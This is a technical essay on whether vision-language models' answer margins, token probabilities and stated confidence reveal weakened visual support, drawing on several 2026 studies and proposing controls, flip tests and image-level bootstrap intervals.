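Patching states from the altered run into the original one can shrink the margin simply by damaging the model, so the researchers would also need to try states from an unrelated image. They would need the separate logits of "yes" and "no" to see which one moved, as well as the two controls missing from the POPE margins, a mask elsewhere in the image and questions whose correct answer is "no". Zhang and Nanda warn that unnatural inputs can disrupt a model's internal mechanisms, which is a reason to repeat the experiment with objects partly hidden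 behind ordinary things, such as a chair behind a table.

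## Whether answer scores measure the model's confidence

Patching could show where in the model a margin shrinks, but not whether the margin is the right thing to measure. The margin is the difference between two scores under one prompt. If p(yes) is 0.93, 93% of sampled replies to that exact prompt would begin with "yes". Calling this figure the model's confidence that the picture contains a chair is a further claim. Confidence in that sense should agree with what the model writes, and it shouldn't change much when someone rewords the question.

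Weakened support is measured by comparing scores for the same question under the same prompt, so the change in scores is real even if the scores are a poor guide to the model's confidence. The change may not matter beyond that prompt, though.

### Agreement with the written answer

When a model answers a yes/no question immediately under greedy decoding, the margin and the answer necessarily match, but they can differ when the model writes out its working first.

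Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, gave six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters two arithmetic problems at once, one as a picture of text and the other as plain text. The problems had different answers, so the model's answer showed which source it had followed. The researchers made one source progressively harder to read and kept the other clean. They calculated a margin by subtracting the average log-probability per token of the picture problem's answer from that of the plain-text problem's answer, scoring both without letting the model work through the problems first. When the models solved the problems step by step, the sign of the margin matched the source whose answer they wrote in 75.4% of 26,893 observations.

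Agreement between the written answers and the margins ranged from 58.6% for Qwen2-VL-2B with degraded text to 86.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with degraded pictures. Some of this agreement may be due to chance. If a model followed the plain text in 90% of its written answers and 90% of its margins also favored the plain text, the two would agree 82% of the time even if they were unrelated on individual questions. The published percentages don't correct for this.

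They also exclude written answers that matched neither source. Judging by the numbers of questions, models and conditions, the 26,893 observations are about 40% of all trials. In most of the others, the model presumably wrote a third answer or no answer that the researchers could extract. A margin between two candidates can't show when this happened.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) also checked whether larger scores agree better with the model's choices in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*. They paired images with passages that supported a different answer, such as a blue sky with a passage describing it as gray. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, then scored the two answers directly. Next, they offered the same answers as options A and B, let the model reason, and repeated the question with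 the letters swapped. They kept only the pairs in which the model chose the same answer both times. The last three columns divide these pairs by the size of the score.

| Model | Pairs kept | Agreement, all | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.9% | 81.3% | 67.1% | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.6% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma3-4B | 76.7% | 79.5% | 63.7% | 83.4% | 91.5% |
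| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 78.1% | 75.3% | 62.8% | 81.3% | 81.8% |

An answer with a large lead was thus much more likely to remain the model's choice after reasoning, as expected if the size of the margin, and not just its sign, measures support. In GLM, however, agreement barely rises between the middle and largest thirds, so increasing an already large score further may mean little. The filter probably also raises the figures, because many of the pairs it removes are likely to have small margins.

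### Wording and format

The 20% to 25% of pairs that failed the filter are evidence that format affects the model's choice. Swapping the letters didn't change the image, the passage or the candidate answers, but the model didn't choose the same answer both times. Random variation between replies could explain some of these cases.

Barua and colleagues found a more extreme effect in the scores of Gemma3-4B, which would write "No" with a capital letter but gave almost no probability to the lowercase "no" they were scoring. They therefore started its reply with "The answer is". In a test on 90 examples, this raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers, at the first token where they differ, from 0.00000003 to 0.595.

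The margin can be calculated with or without the added words, but without them it compares two continuations that the model would almost never write. Bucarelli and colleagues had the same problem with the answer "white". Reporting the combined probability of the scored answers would reveal such cases. In Tan and colleagues' POPE tests, "yes" and "no" together had nearly all of the probability, so the margin compares replies the model would give.

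When answers are several tokens long, the result can also depend on how researchers combine the token probabilities. Suppose the tokens of "light blue" have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and the single token "gray" has 0.3. The joint probability of "light blue" is 0.18, so "gray" leads by 0.51 in log-probability. If we average the log-probabilities over tokens instead, "light blue" leads by 0.35. Both studies use the average to avoid penalizing long answers. Ghosh and colleagues tried other length adjustments and found that these changed the size of their main effect but not its direction.

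Changes in the margin also depend on the prompt's wording. Ghosh and colleagues measured how far the margin moved towards the clean source when they degraded the text, and subtracted the corresponding movement when they degraded the picture. They compared their original prompt with a neutral one in five models. The median difference was positive under both prompts in all five, but its size changed significantly in four. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell from 0.813 to 0.060.

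A study that used only one of these prompts would therefore have found the right direction in all five models, but its estimate of the size could have been far off. The same may be true of the fall of 2.36 that Lan and colleagues measured under their black mask, since asking "Is a chair visible?" or "Does this room have a chair?" could give a different figure.

### Scores under a fixed prompt

When the prompt stays the same, the scores respond to evidence in a fairly regular way. Barua and colleagues measured the lead of the passage's answer over the image's answer in four situations: with the question alone, with the passage, with the image, and with both. They then predicted the last lead from the other three:

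s_both = β_T × (s_text − s_question) + β_V × (s_image − s_question) + s_question

Each difference in brackets is how much one source moves the score. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and dataset. Both would be 1 if the scores were exact log-odds and the model combined independent evidence by Bayes' rule.

In an invented example, suppose the question alone gives a score of −0.5, the passage moves the score by 4 with a weight of 0.5, and the image moves it by −4 with a weight of 0.8. The combined score is 2 − 3.2 − 0.5 = −1.7, so the image's answer leads. If blur reduces the image's contribution from −4 to −2.5, the score becomes −0.5, and the same answer leads by less. If blur reduces the contribution to −1, the score becomes 0.7, and the answer flips to the passage's.

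The researchers fitted the weights using conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the scores for new questions with both sources degraded. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Gemma3-4B. The same weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels and made the passages vaguer instead of blurring images and replacing words. A rule that used the larger of the two single-source scores explained 22 to 35 percentage points less of the variance.

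The scores follow the strength of the evidence closely, so they probably don't reflect only formatting. In this setting, the formula predicts an unchanged answer with a smaller margin when the image contributes less. But setting both weights to 1 lowered the explained variance by 14 to 32 points, so the scores aren't those of an ideal Bayesian observer. A fall of 2 units may represent different losses of evidence in different models.

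### Answer probability after a chain of thought

Many newer models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, argue that the probability of the final answer then mostly reflects how well that answer fits the chain. The chain has usually already determined the answer, whether or not it is correct.

They tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. They cut each chain after t tokens, added the marker that introduces the answer, and measured the probability of the answer the model had eventually given:

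rise(t) = P(final answer | question, image, first t tokens) − P(final answer | question, image)

If the final answer has a probability of 0.40 without reasoning, 0.55 halfway through the chain and 0.98 at the end, its probability has risen from the no-reasoning level by 0.15 at the halfway point and by 0.58 at the end. Welch and colleagues plotted the average rise separately for chains ending in right and wrong answers, and the two curves stayed close together throughout.

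Some rise is inevitable, because the researchers tracked the answer that each chain led to. But the rise was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones, which supports their argument because it means the extra probability told them little about whether the answer was correct. Subtracting the starting value removes any lead that the right answers had from the beginning, so the curves don't show that right and wrong answers ended with equal probabilities.

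Welch and colleagues tested whether stating the answer in the chain contributes to the effect by masking every exact mention of the answer and scoring the same answer again. The table shows how well the answer's probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It includes only questions where the chain mentioned the final answer. The OK-VQA questions are about photographs and require outside knowledge.

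| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer almost restored the original ranking. It helped much less on MathVista, perhaps because a calculation can determine a result without stating it. Masking random tokens on MathVista made the ranking worse, so masking may also have damaged useful steps.

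Welch and colleagues also had the model reason and answer several times within one conversation. After the first round, the answer's probability was close to 1, although they say the model was not becoming more accurate.

This creates a problem for measuring weakened support. Suppose a model looks at a kitchen with the chair masked and writes, "There is a chair beside the table." Its next answer will be "yes" with a probability near 1, much as it would be for the original picture. The margin at the answer may hardly change even if the model was much less likely to write that sentence about the masked picture. The overall probability of "yes" is

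P(yes | picture) = sum over chains r of P(r | picture) × P(yes | picture, r)

When the last factor is close to 0 or 1, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which chain the model writes. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by sampling several chains for each picture and counting the answers. If all ten chains for the original picture end in "yes" but only seven of ten do for the masked one, support has probably weakened, even if each "yes" had a probability of 0.99 after its own chain.

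Scoring the answer before any reasoning avoids the problem but measures something slightly different. In the two agreement studies, the highest-scoring answer before reasoning differed from the one the model gave after reasoning in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the cases compared. Reusing the reasoning chain from the original picture to score the answer for the masked picture would be worse, because the chain may already state that the chair is there.

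### Offering "unknown" as an answer

A model could also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the options for their POPE questions and counted how often each model chose it.

| Model | Original | Three quarters black | 75% noise | Plain black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1% | 5% | 81% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 9% | 78% | 0% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 1% | 2% | 16% | 0% |
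| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

They conclude that current models have little ability to express uncertainty when evidence is missing. The two exceptions under noise were Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma, whose accuracy on the ordinary yes/no questions with the same noise had also fallen furthest, to 60% and 54%. The other five models still got 65% to 75% right, which partly explains why they chose "unknown" less often, but a model that is wrong on a quarter or more of the questions should arguably choose it sometimes.

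The same two models never chose "unknown" for the plain black picture. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the zeros under noise, because "no" is a reasonable answer about a black picture, whereas noise can hide a chair.

Like top-1 accuracy, a count of how often a model chooses "unknown" misses changes in probability that don't change the answer. If the probability of "unknown" rises from 0.001 to 0.3 while "yes" stays at 0.6, the count stays the same. In Lan and colleagues' margin table, "yes" and "no" were about equally probable for the plain black picture, yet six of the seven models never chose "unknown" for it. Publishing the probability of "unknown" as well would show whether the uncertainty was present in the scores but too weak to change the answer.

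### Asking for a number

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 10. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a response affect this number. They used two models, Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it trained to state better-calibrated confidence, VL-Calibration-4B. Each response consisted of a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The researchers replaced one part with an alternative, kept the rest the same, and compared the model's probabilities for the eleven possible numbers before and after the change. They counted the confidence as unchanged when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions was at most 0.1.

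| Part replaced | Unchanged, Qwen3-VL-4B | Unchanged, VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The ranges cover four mathematical benchmarks. Yang and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is largely independent of the response that precedes it. This fits the results for the trained model's descriptions and answers, but not for the original model's reasoning, because replacing that reasoning changed the stated confidence about four times out of five. Unchanged confidence isn't always a mistake, since two different descriptions of an image may be equally good and the model can still see the image.

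The researchers next blocked the model's attention to increasing shares of its own response. Stated confidence fell slightly as they blocked up to 75%, then rose when they blocked everything. Without any reasoning to assess, the model may give a number that suits that kind of question in general. This could also explain how a model can be well calibrated on average without assessing each response. If it gives high numbers on easy kinds of question and low numbers on hard ones, its calibration error can be small even when those numbers don't reflect mistakes in its reasoning.

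Yang and colleagues also looked at expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original model's responses and 57.2% of the trained model's. They measured confidence just before each phrase and at the end of the sentence. On a scale from 0 to 1, it changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, with no general tendency to fall. A fall isn't always appropriate, because "wait" may introduce a correction that improves the reasoning. But in one example, the original model gave 9 out of 10 to a response with six expressions of doubt and a wrong final answer.

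None of these tests altered the image, so they don't show whether a model's stated confidence would reveal weakened support. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that VLMs' stated confidence is insensitive to degraded images. If so, it would be a poor substitute for the margin. Stated confidence also isn't fully independent of token scores, since the researchers computed their average confidence from the probabilities of the digits.

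### Models that don't expose their scores

Ghosh and colleagues couldn't compute margins for GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash because the providers' interfaces don't return scores for user-supplied answers. Instead, they counted written answers on 229 charts paired with reports that gave a different answer. Of GPT-5.6-Luna's answers that matched one of the two sources, 96.5% followed the chart when the chart was slightly degraded, and 98.5% did when the report was slightly degraded. Because nearly all of these answers followed the chart, support for it could weaken considerably without any visible effect. More severe damage to the chart moved both models sharply towards the report.

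One could therefore increase the damage until each answer flips and use that level as a rough substitute for the margin, since an answer with strong support should withstand more damage than one with weak support. But the level also depends on how quickly the damage removes the relevant evidence. A blur that hides a small object may leave a large one recognizable, so it's safer to compare levels for the same question than across questions.

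Repeated sampling also needs only the written answers. Welch and colleagues sampled ten replies per question and measured confidence as the share that gave the most common answer. Unlike answer probability, this share didn't systematically rise when the models reasoned first.

Ten replies are too few to measure most drops in support on a single question. Under the black mask, the median probability of "yes" was 0.92, and at that probability ten independent replies would all be "yes" 43% of the time. Distinguishing 0.92 from 0.99 by two standard errors takes about 70 replies for each picture. Averaging over many questions reduces the number needed for each, but the result then describes the set of questions rather than any one answer.

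Answers to repeated requests can differ even when the settings are meant to prevent it. Ghosh and colleagues ran the same clean arithmetic problems twice through GPT-5.6-Luna with randomness turned down as far as the interface allowed. The model followed the plain text in 65.9% of usable answers the first time and 60.2% the second. A comparison of original and altered images through such an interface therefore needs at least two runs of the originals, to show how much the answers vary without any alteration.

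## What a smaller margin predicts and what to report beside accuracy

When a correct answer stays ranked first but by a smaller margin, a user who sees only the answer is unaffected at that moment. The smaller margin matters if it makes a later mistake more likely, for example when the next photograph of the same kitchen is slightly darker. There is a simple argument that it does, but most published tests concern a related claim, that low-confidence answers are more often wrong.

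### Room for a further disturbance

The noise model that *The Vulnerability Window* applied to compression illustrates the effect of a smaller margin. If a further disturbance adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the margin, an answer with a margin of 5 flips 0.6% of the time, and one with a margin of 2 flips 16% of the time. An answer whose margin has dropped from 5 to 2 is therefore about 25 times as likely to flip.

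The link between a small lead and a flipped answer is partly arithmetic. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves for image classifiers that an alteration can flip an answer only if the answer's logit lead was no larger than the change in its own logit plus the largest change in any other logit. An alteration that moves every logit by less than 2.5 therefore can't flip an answer that leads by 5. The same limit applies when a VLM chooses a single token, but it can't be used to predict how far a real disturbance will move the logits.

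The illustration also assumes that the size of the disturbances doesn't depend on the margin. If their standard deviation were always 40% of the margin, it would be 2 for a margin of 5 and 0.8 for a margin of 2. Both answers would then flip 0.6% of the time, so the smaller margin wouldn't predict more flips.

### Confidence as a warning of wrong answers

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels. The photographs were clean or had one of six kinds of damage, such as blur, glare or low light, at three strengths. This gave 3,800 predictions. Confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Some results for Qwen2-VL-2B follow, with 95% intervals for the AUROC of its confidence.

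| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.92 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.92 | 0.83–0.99 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.91 | 0.80–0.98 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.62 | 0.48–0.75 |

The AUROC reached 0.99 in some conditions, but the highest values are weak evidence because there were hardly any errors. At 99% accuracy the model made one mistake, and an AUROC of 0.92 means only that the model was less confident in that answer than in 92% of its correct ones. The result for severe glare, with 13 errors, is better evidence that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

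In severe low light, falling confidence gave almost no warning of errors. Accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, while average confidence fell by only 0.057. SmolVLM's accuracy dropped from 97% to 42%, and its AUROC was 0.54. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the model answers.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) then used the same kinds of damage to compare model size and precision. Averaged over all conditions, Qwen2-VL-2B with 16-bit weights had an accuracy of 90.4% and an AUROC of 0.95. With 4-bit weights, its accuracy fell only slightly, to 88.8%, but its AUROC fell to 0.80. Lower precision therefore reduced the usefulness of the 2B model's confidence much more than it reduced accuracy. The 7B model with 4-bit weights did best on both measures, at 93.5% and 0.98.

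The follow-up also tested using confidence to decide when a model should answer. Ferdous set a threshold at which each model would answer questions about 90% of the clean photographs, then kept it for the damaged ones. Under severe glare, the 4-bit 2B model still answered 65% of the questions and got 18% of those wrong, while the 7B model answered 44% and made no errors. In severe low light, the 7B model answered 39%, also without error, so its confidence did fall when the evidence was poor. With only 39 answers, however, its true error rate there could be up to about 7%.

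The two studies' results conflict in one condition. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B with 16-bit weights got 22% right in the first study and 60% in the second, on what should be the same 100 photographs. A different prompt or different rules for matching answers to labels could be responsible, so the most striking failure in the first study may depend on details of the setup.

Confidence can also be nearly the same for every answer. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 4-bit weights had a confidence of about 0.999 throughout VQAv2, although it got only 55.6% of 2,000 questions right under an approximate scoring rule. That confidence is badly miscalibrated, but the margins may still have varied, because even large differences in margin barely change a probability this close to 1.

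Another warning sign is an answer that changes when the input is altered. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 27 altered versions of each image in NaturalBench, a set of questions that each come with two images requiring different answers. The model answered 78.7% of the original questions correctly. For 71% of the questions, no image alteration changed its answer. It was right on 88% of these, which implies an accuracy of roughly 56% on the rest. When the answer also stayed the same under rewording and translation of the question, the model was right 91% of the time.

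Stability under altered images correlated at 0.76 with the model's confidence, so the two signals overlap a good deal. But testing stability requires no access to scores, and it can even be done with another model. One classifier was trained to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right from the stability of small open models. At 92% precision, it identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% for Gemini's own confidence. Zhang's sensitivity index for blurred regions predicted errors much less reliably.

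### Which answers flip

Detecting errors by margin means comparing answers to different questions to find which are wrong now. This is a different task from following one question and showing that a fall in its answer's margin predicts that the answer will flip under further disturbance. Error detection would miss a confidently wrong answer, but that answer may be perfectly stable.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, come closer by measuring which answers flip. They asked four VLMs yes/no questions about images, then repeated each question followed by an unrelated Wikipedia passage. They grouped the questions by original margin. In every model and benchmark they plotted, flips became rarer as the margin grew.

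The disturbance did depend on the margin, though. Wang and colleagues always subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes", whichever is correct. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the result after adding the text was close to

new margin = 0.55 × old margin − 1.05

A "yes" with a margin of 5 drops to 1.7, and one with a margin of 2 drops to 0.05. The stronger answer loses more, 3.3 units against 1.95, but keeps a clear lead. Any "yes" that started below about 1.9 should flip. A "no" with a margin of 5 drops to 3.8, while one with a margin of 2 rises slightly. In this case, small margins predict flips only for "yes" answers, an asymmetry that the illustration with symmetric random noise does not show.

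Wang and colleagues explain the formula's shape through attention. The tokens of the added text take some attention away from the original tokens, which shrinks the original tokens' contribution and adds one from the text. They offer this as an approximation rather than a full causal account.

It is less clear how many answers changed. In the main results, the unrelated text flipped 2.3% of LLaVA's answers on POPE, with or without a preceding line saying that the text might describe the image. In a later experiment on correcting the margins, which uses a similar line, the text flipped 16.6% before correction. Inverting the fitted formula cuts this to 6.1%, so most of these flips seem to result from the systematic shift.

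Text-only models show a similar pattern. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) gave six language models altered versions of French questions and divided the originally correct answers into quarters by the gap between the two highest probabilities. In all six models, answers in the quarter with the smallest gaps flipped most often, under both mild and strong alterations.

For models that write out their reasoning, the relevant gap may be at a single token. Jung and colleagues looked at cases in which a slight change to the image had changed the final answer and compared the two replies token by token. The two most probable candidates were less than 0.3 apart in probability at 93.0% of the tokens where the model's predictions diverged and at 11.7% of those where they agreed. Because agreement was much more common, these counts imply that predictions diverged at only about one in five tokens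 with a small gap, compared with about one in 400 tokens with a larger gap.

A large margin does not guarantee a stable answer either. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* opens with a photograph of butterflies for which a two-pixel shift changes the answer from "yes" to "no". As the shift varies, the probability of the answer swings widely rather than staying near 0.5. Shifting such a picture changes the score by a large amount relative to almost any margin, so the original score does little to predict whether the answer will change.

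### Following one answer

All of these results compare questions that started with different margins, and those questions also differ in other ways. A question about a small fork may have a small margin because the fork occupies few pixels, which also makes the answer easy to disturb. If a mask lowers the margin on a question about a large chair, that answer won't necessarily become as fragile as the one about the fork.

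A direct test would apply the same further disturbances to both versions of one picture:

1. Choose questions that the model answers correctly for both the original and the altered picture. Suppose the margins for one question are 5.0 and 2.4.
2. Apply the same set of small disturbances, such as 40 shifts and changes in brightness, to each version.
3. Count the flips for each version and compare them within the question.
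4. Check whether questions that lost more margin also show a larger rise in flips.

With normally distributed disturbances, as in the earlier illustration, the flip rates for this question would be 0.6% and 12%. If many questions showed no difference between the two versions, the smaller margin would not have predicted flips under those disturbances. The test should also include edited pictures that don't lower the margin, because an edit could make the model less stable for another reason. The nearest published evidence, from Wang and colleagues, makes the prediction plausible but doesn't test it on two versions of the same question.

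### What accuracy measures well

Accuracy is the right measure for someone who will use the top answer under the conditions of the test. If a system reads a label and acts on it, a correct reading is equally useful with a margin of 1 or 10. Researchers can also calculate accuracy for closed models and compare it across models.

Margins are much harder to compare across models. If we double all of a model's logits, every margin doubles and no answer changes. A model with larger margins may be more reliable, or its logits may only be on a larger scale. Comparing one model's margins before and after an intervention is usually safer, because the scale stays fixed unless the intervention changes it, as compression might.

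Accuracy is the share of questions with a margin above zero. How much a general loss of support lowers accuracy depends on how many margins are close to zero. Suppose a model's margins are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each step of an intervention lowers every margin by 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy | Loss in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.4% | – |
| 4 | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
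| 3 | 93.3% | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 84.1% | 9.2 points |
| 1 | 69.1% | 15.0 points |

Each step removes the same amount of support, but the fourth lowers accuracy about nine times as much as the first. Someone who tested only one step might conclude that the model was robust if it was the first, or that something had suddenly broken if it was the fourth.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a related argument about improvement. Some abilities had seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew, and the paper argues that this was often because of all-or-nothing scoring. If a five-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, and the tokens are independent, then raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 59%. Measures that give partial credit or use the models' probabilities often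 showed steady progress in the same models.

The thresholded score is still valid. Someone who needs a correct five-digit sum has no use for four correct digits, and the point at which answers become wrong matters to anyone relying on them. But a count of right answers is a poor way to find out when a change began or how large it was.

### Margins reported beside accuracy

In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs up to 16 questions about one photograph, either one at a time or all in the same prompt. They reported accuracy and, for 14 models, the average margin on the 1,046 questions with a fixed set of candidate answers. Four of those models show how differently accuracy and average margin can change.

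| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, together | Mean margin, alone | Mean margin, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 8.04 | 7.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.5% | 76.2% | 6.22 | 5.45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 68.6% | 67.6% | 3.45 | 3.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.0% | 69.1% | 3.41 | 3.45 |

Gemma-4-31B became more accurate while its average margin shrank, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost almost four points of accuracy while its average margin stayed about the same. Part of this mismatch may arise because accuracy covers about 1,590 questions and the margins cover only two thirds as many. The averages also mix right answers with wrong ones, so we can't tell from them whether Gemma's correct answers lost support or its wrong answers became more wrong.

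To show weakened support behind unchanged answers, a study needs to report the margin change among answers that stayed correct. The median change and the share of margins that fell by more than a stated amount are more informative than the mean alone. The study should also say how many initially correct answers it excluded because they flipped. Suppose ten correct answers each have a margin of 4, and an intervention lowers eight of the margins by 1 and the other two by 5. The two answers flip, and the remaining eight show an average drop of 1, although the average drop across all ten is 1.8.

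Guo and colleagues report flips in both directions. When Qwen3-VL-32B answered all the questions in one reply, 19.3% of its wrong answers became right and 6.6% of its right answers became wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Jung and colleagues warn that a low flip rate may only mean that the disturbance was too mild to affect the model.

Calibration error and AUROC belong in the same report because a confidence measure can do well on one and poorly on the other. In Ferdous's follow-up, the confidence that the 16-bit 2B model stated in words was better calibrated than its token probabilities, with an error of 0.011 compared with 0.053. But its AUROC was only 0.56, compared with 0.95 for the token probabilities. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is well calibrated, but its confidence can't distinguish its right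 answers from its wrong ones.

Researchers also need to measure calibration on the altered inputs. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Qwen3-14B's answers in the 40% to 50% confidence range averaged about 46% confidence on both the original and the strongly altered questions, but 50.9% of them were right on the originals and only 33.6% on the altered ones. In the first small-model study, Ferdous adjusted Qwen2-VL-2B's confidence to fit clean photographs. The adjustment raised the model's confidence and nearly eliminated its calibration error on those photographs, but increased the error in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

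### Controls and intervals

A smaller margin does not show lost visual evidence without a comparison, because unrelated text can also shrink it. Wang and colleagues' formula for the effect of such text on LLaVA would lower the mean "yes" margin that Lan and colleagues measured on unaltered images from 4.56 to about 1.5. That fall of 3.1 units, with no change to the picture, is larger than the 2.36-unit fall under the black mask. These two falls are only roughly comparable, because the prompts differ and the mask results may not come from the same model. But in an experiment restricted to "yes" questions, the whole 3.1-unit fall would look like weakened support, although about one unit of it is a general lean towards "no".

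Three controls would help separate these causes: a mask of the same size over an irrelevant region, questions whose correct answer is "no", and a blank image. The mask experiment lacked the first two. Studies that score only the first token should also report the combined probability of the candidate answers.

Pictures for which the answer should change are also useful. BEAF creates them by removing objects, and *VisualFLIP* (2026) covers other small edits too, such as changes to the number of objects or to a visible attribute.

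Finally, the uncertainty should reflect the number of images as well as the number of questions. Guo and colleagues' 1,597 questions come from 100 photographs, and an unusually dark or crowded photograph can affect all 16 of its questions. A bootstrap that resamples images takes this into account:

1. Draw 100 photographs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep every question about each photograph, with its scores before and after the intervention.
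3. Recalculate the margin change, the flips in each direction and the calibration measures.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If results for two questions about the same photograph have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of an average over 16 questions per photograph is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4 times what it would be for independent questions, so the correct interval is twice as wide. On POPE, resampling images also keeps the three copies of each "yes" question together, so they don't count as separate evidence.
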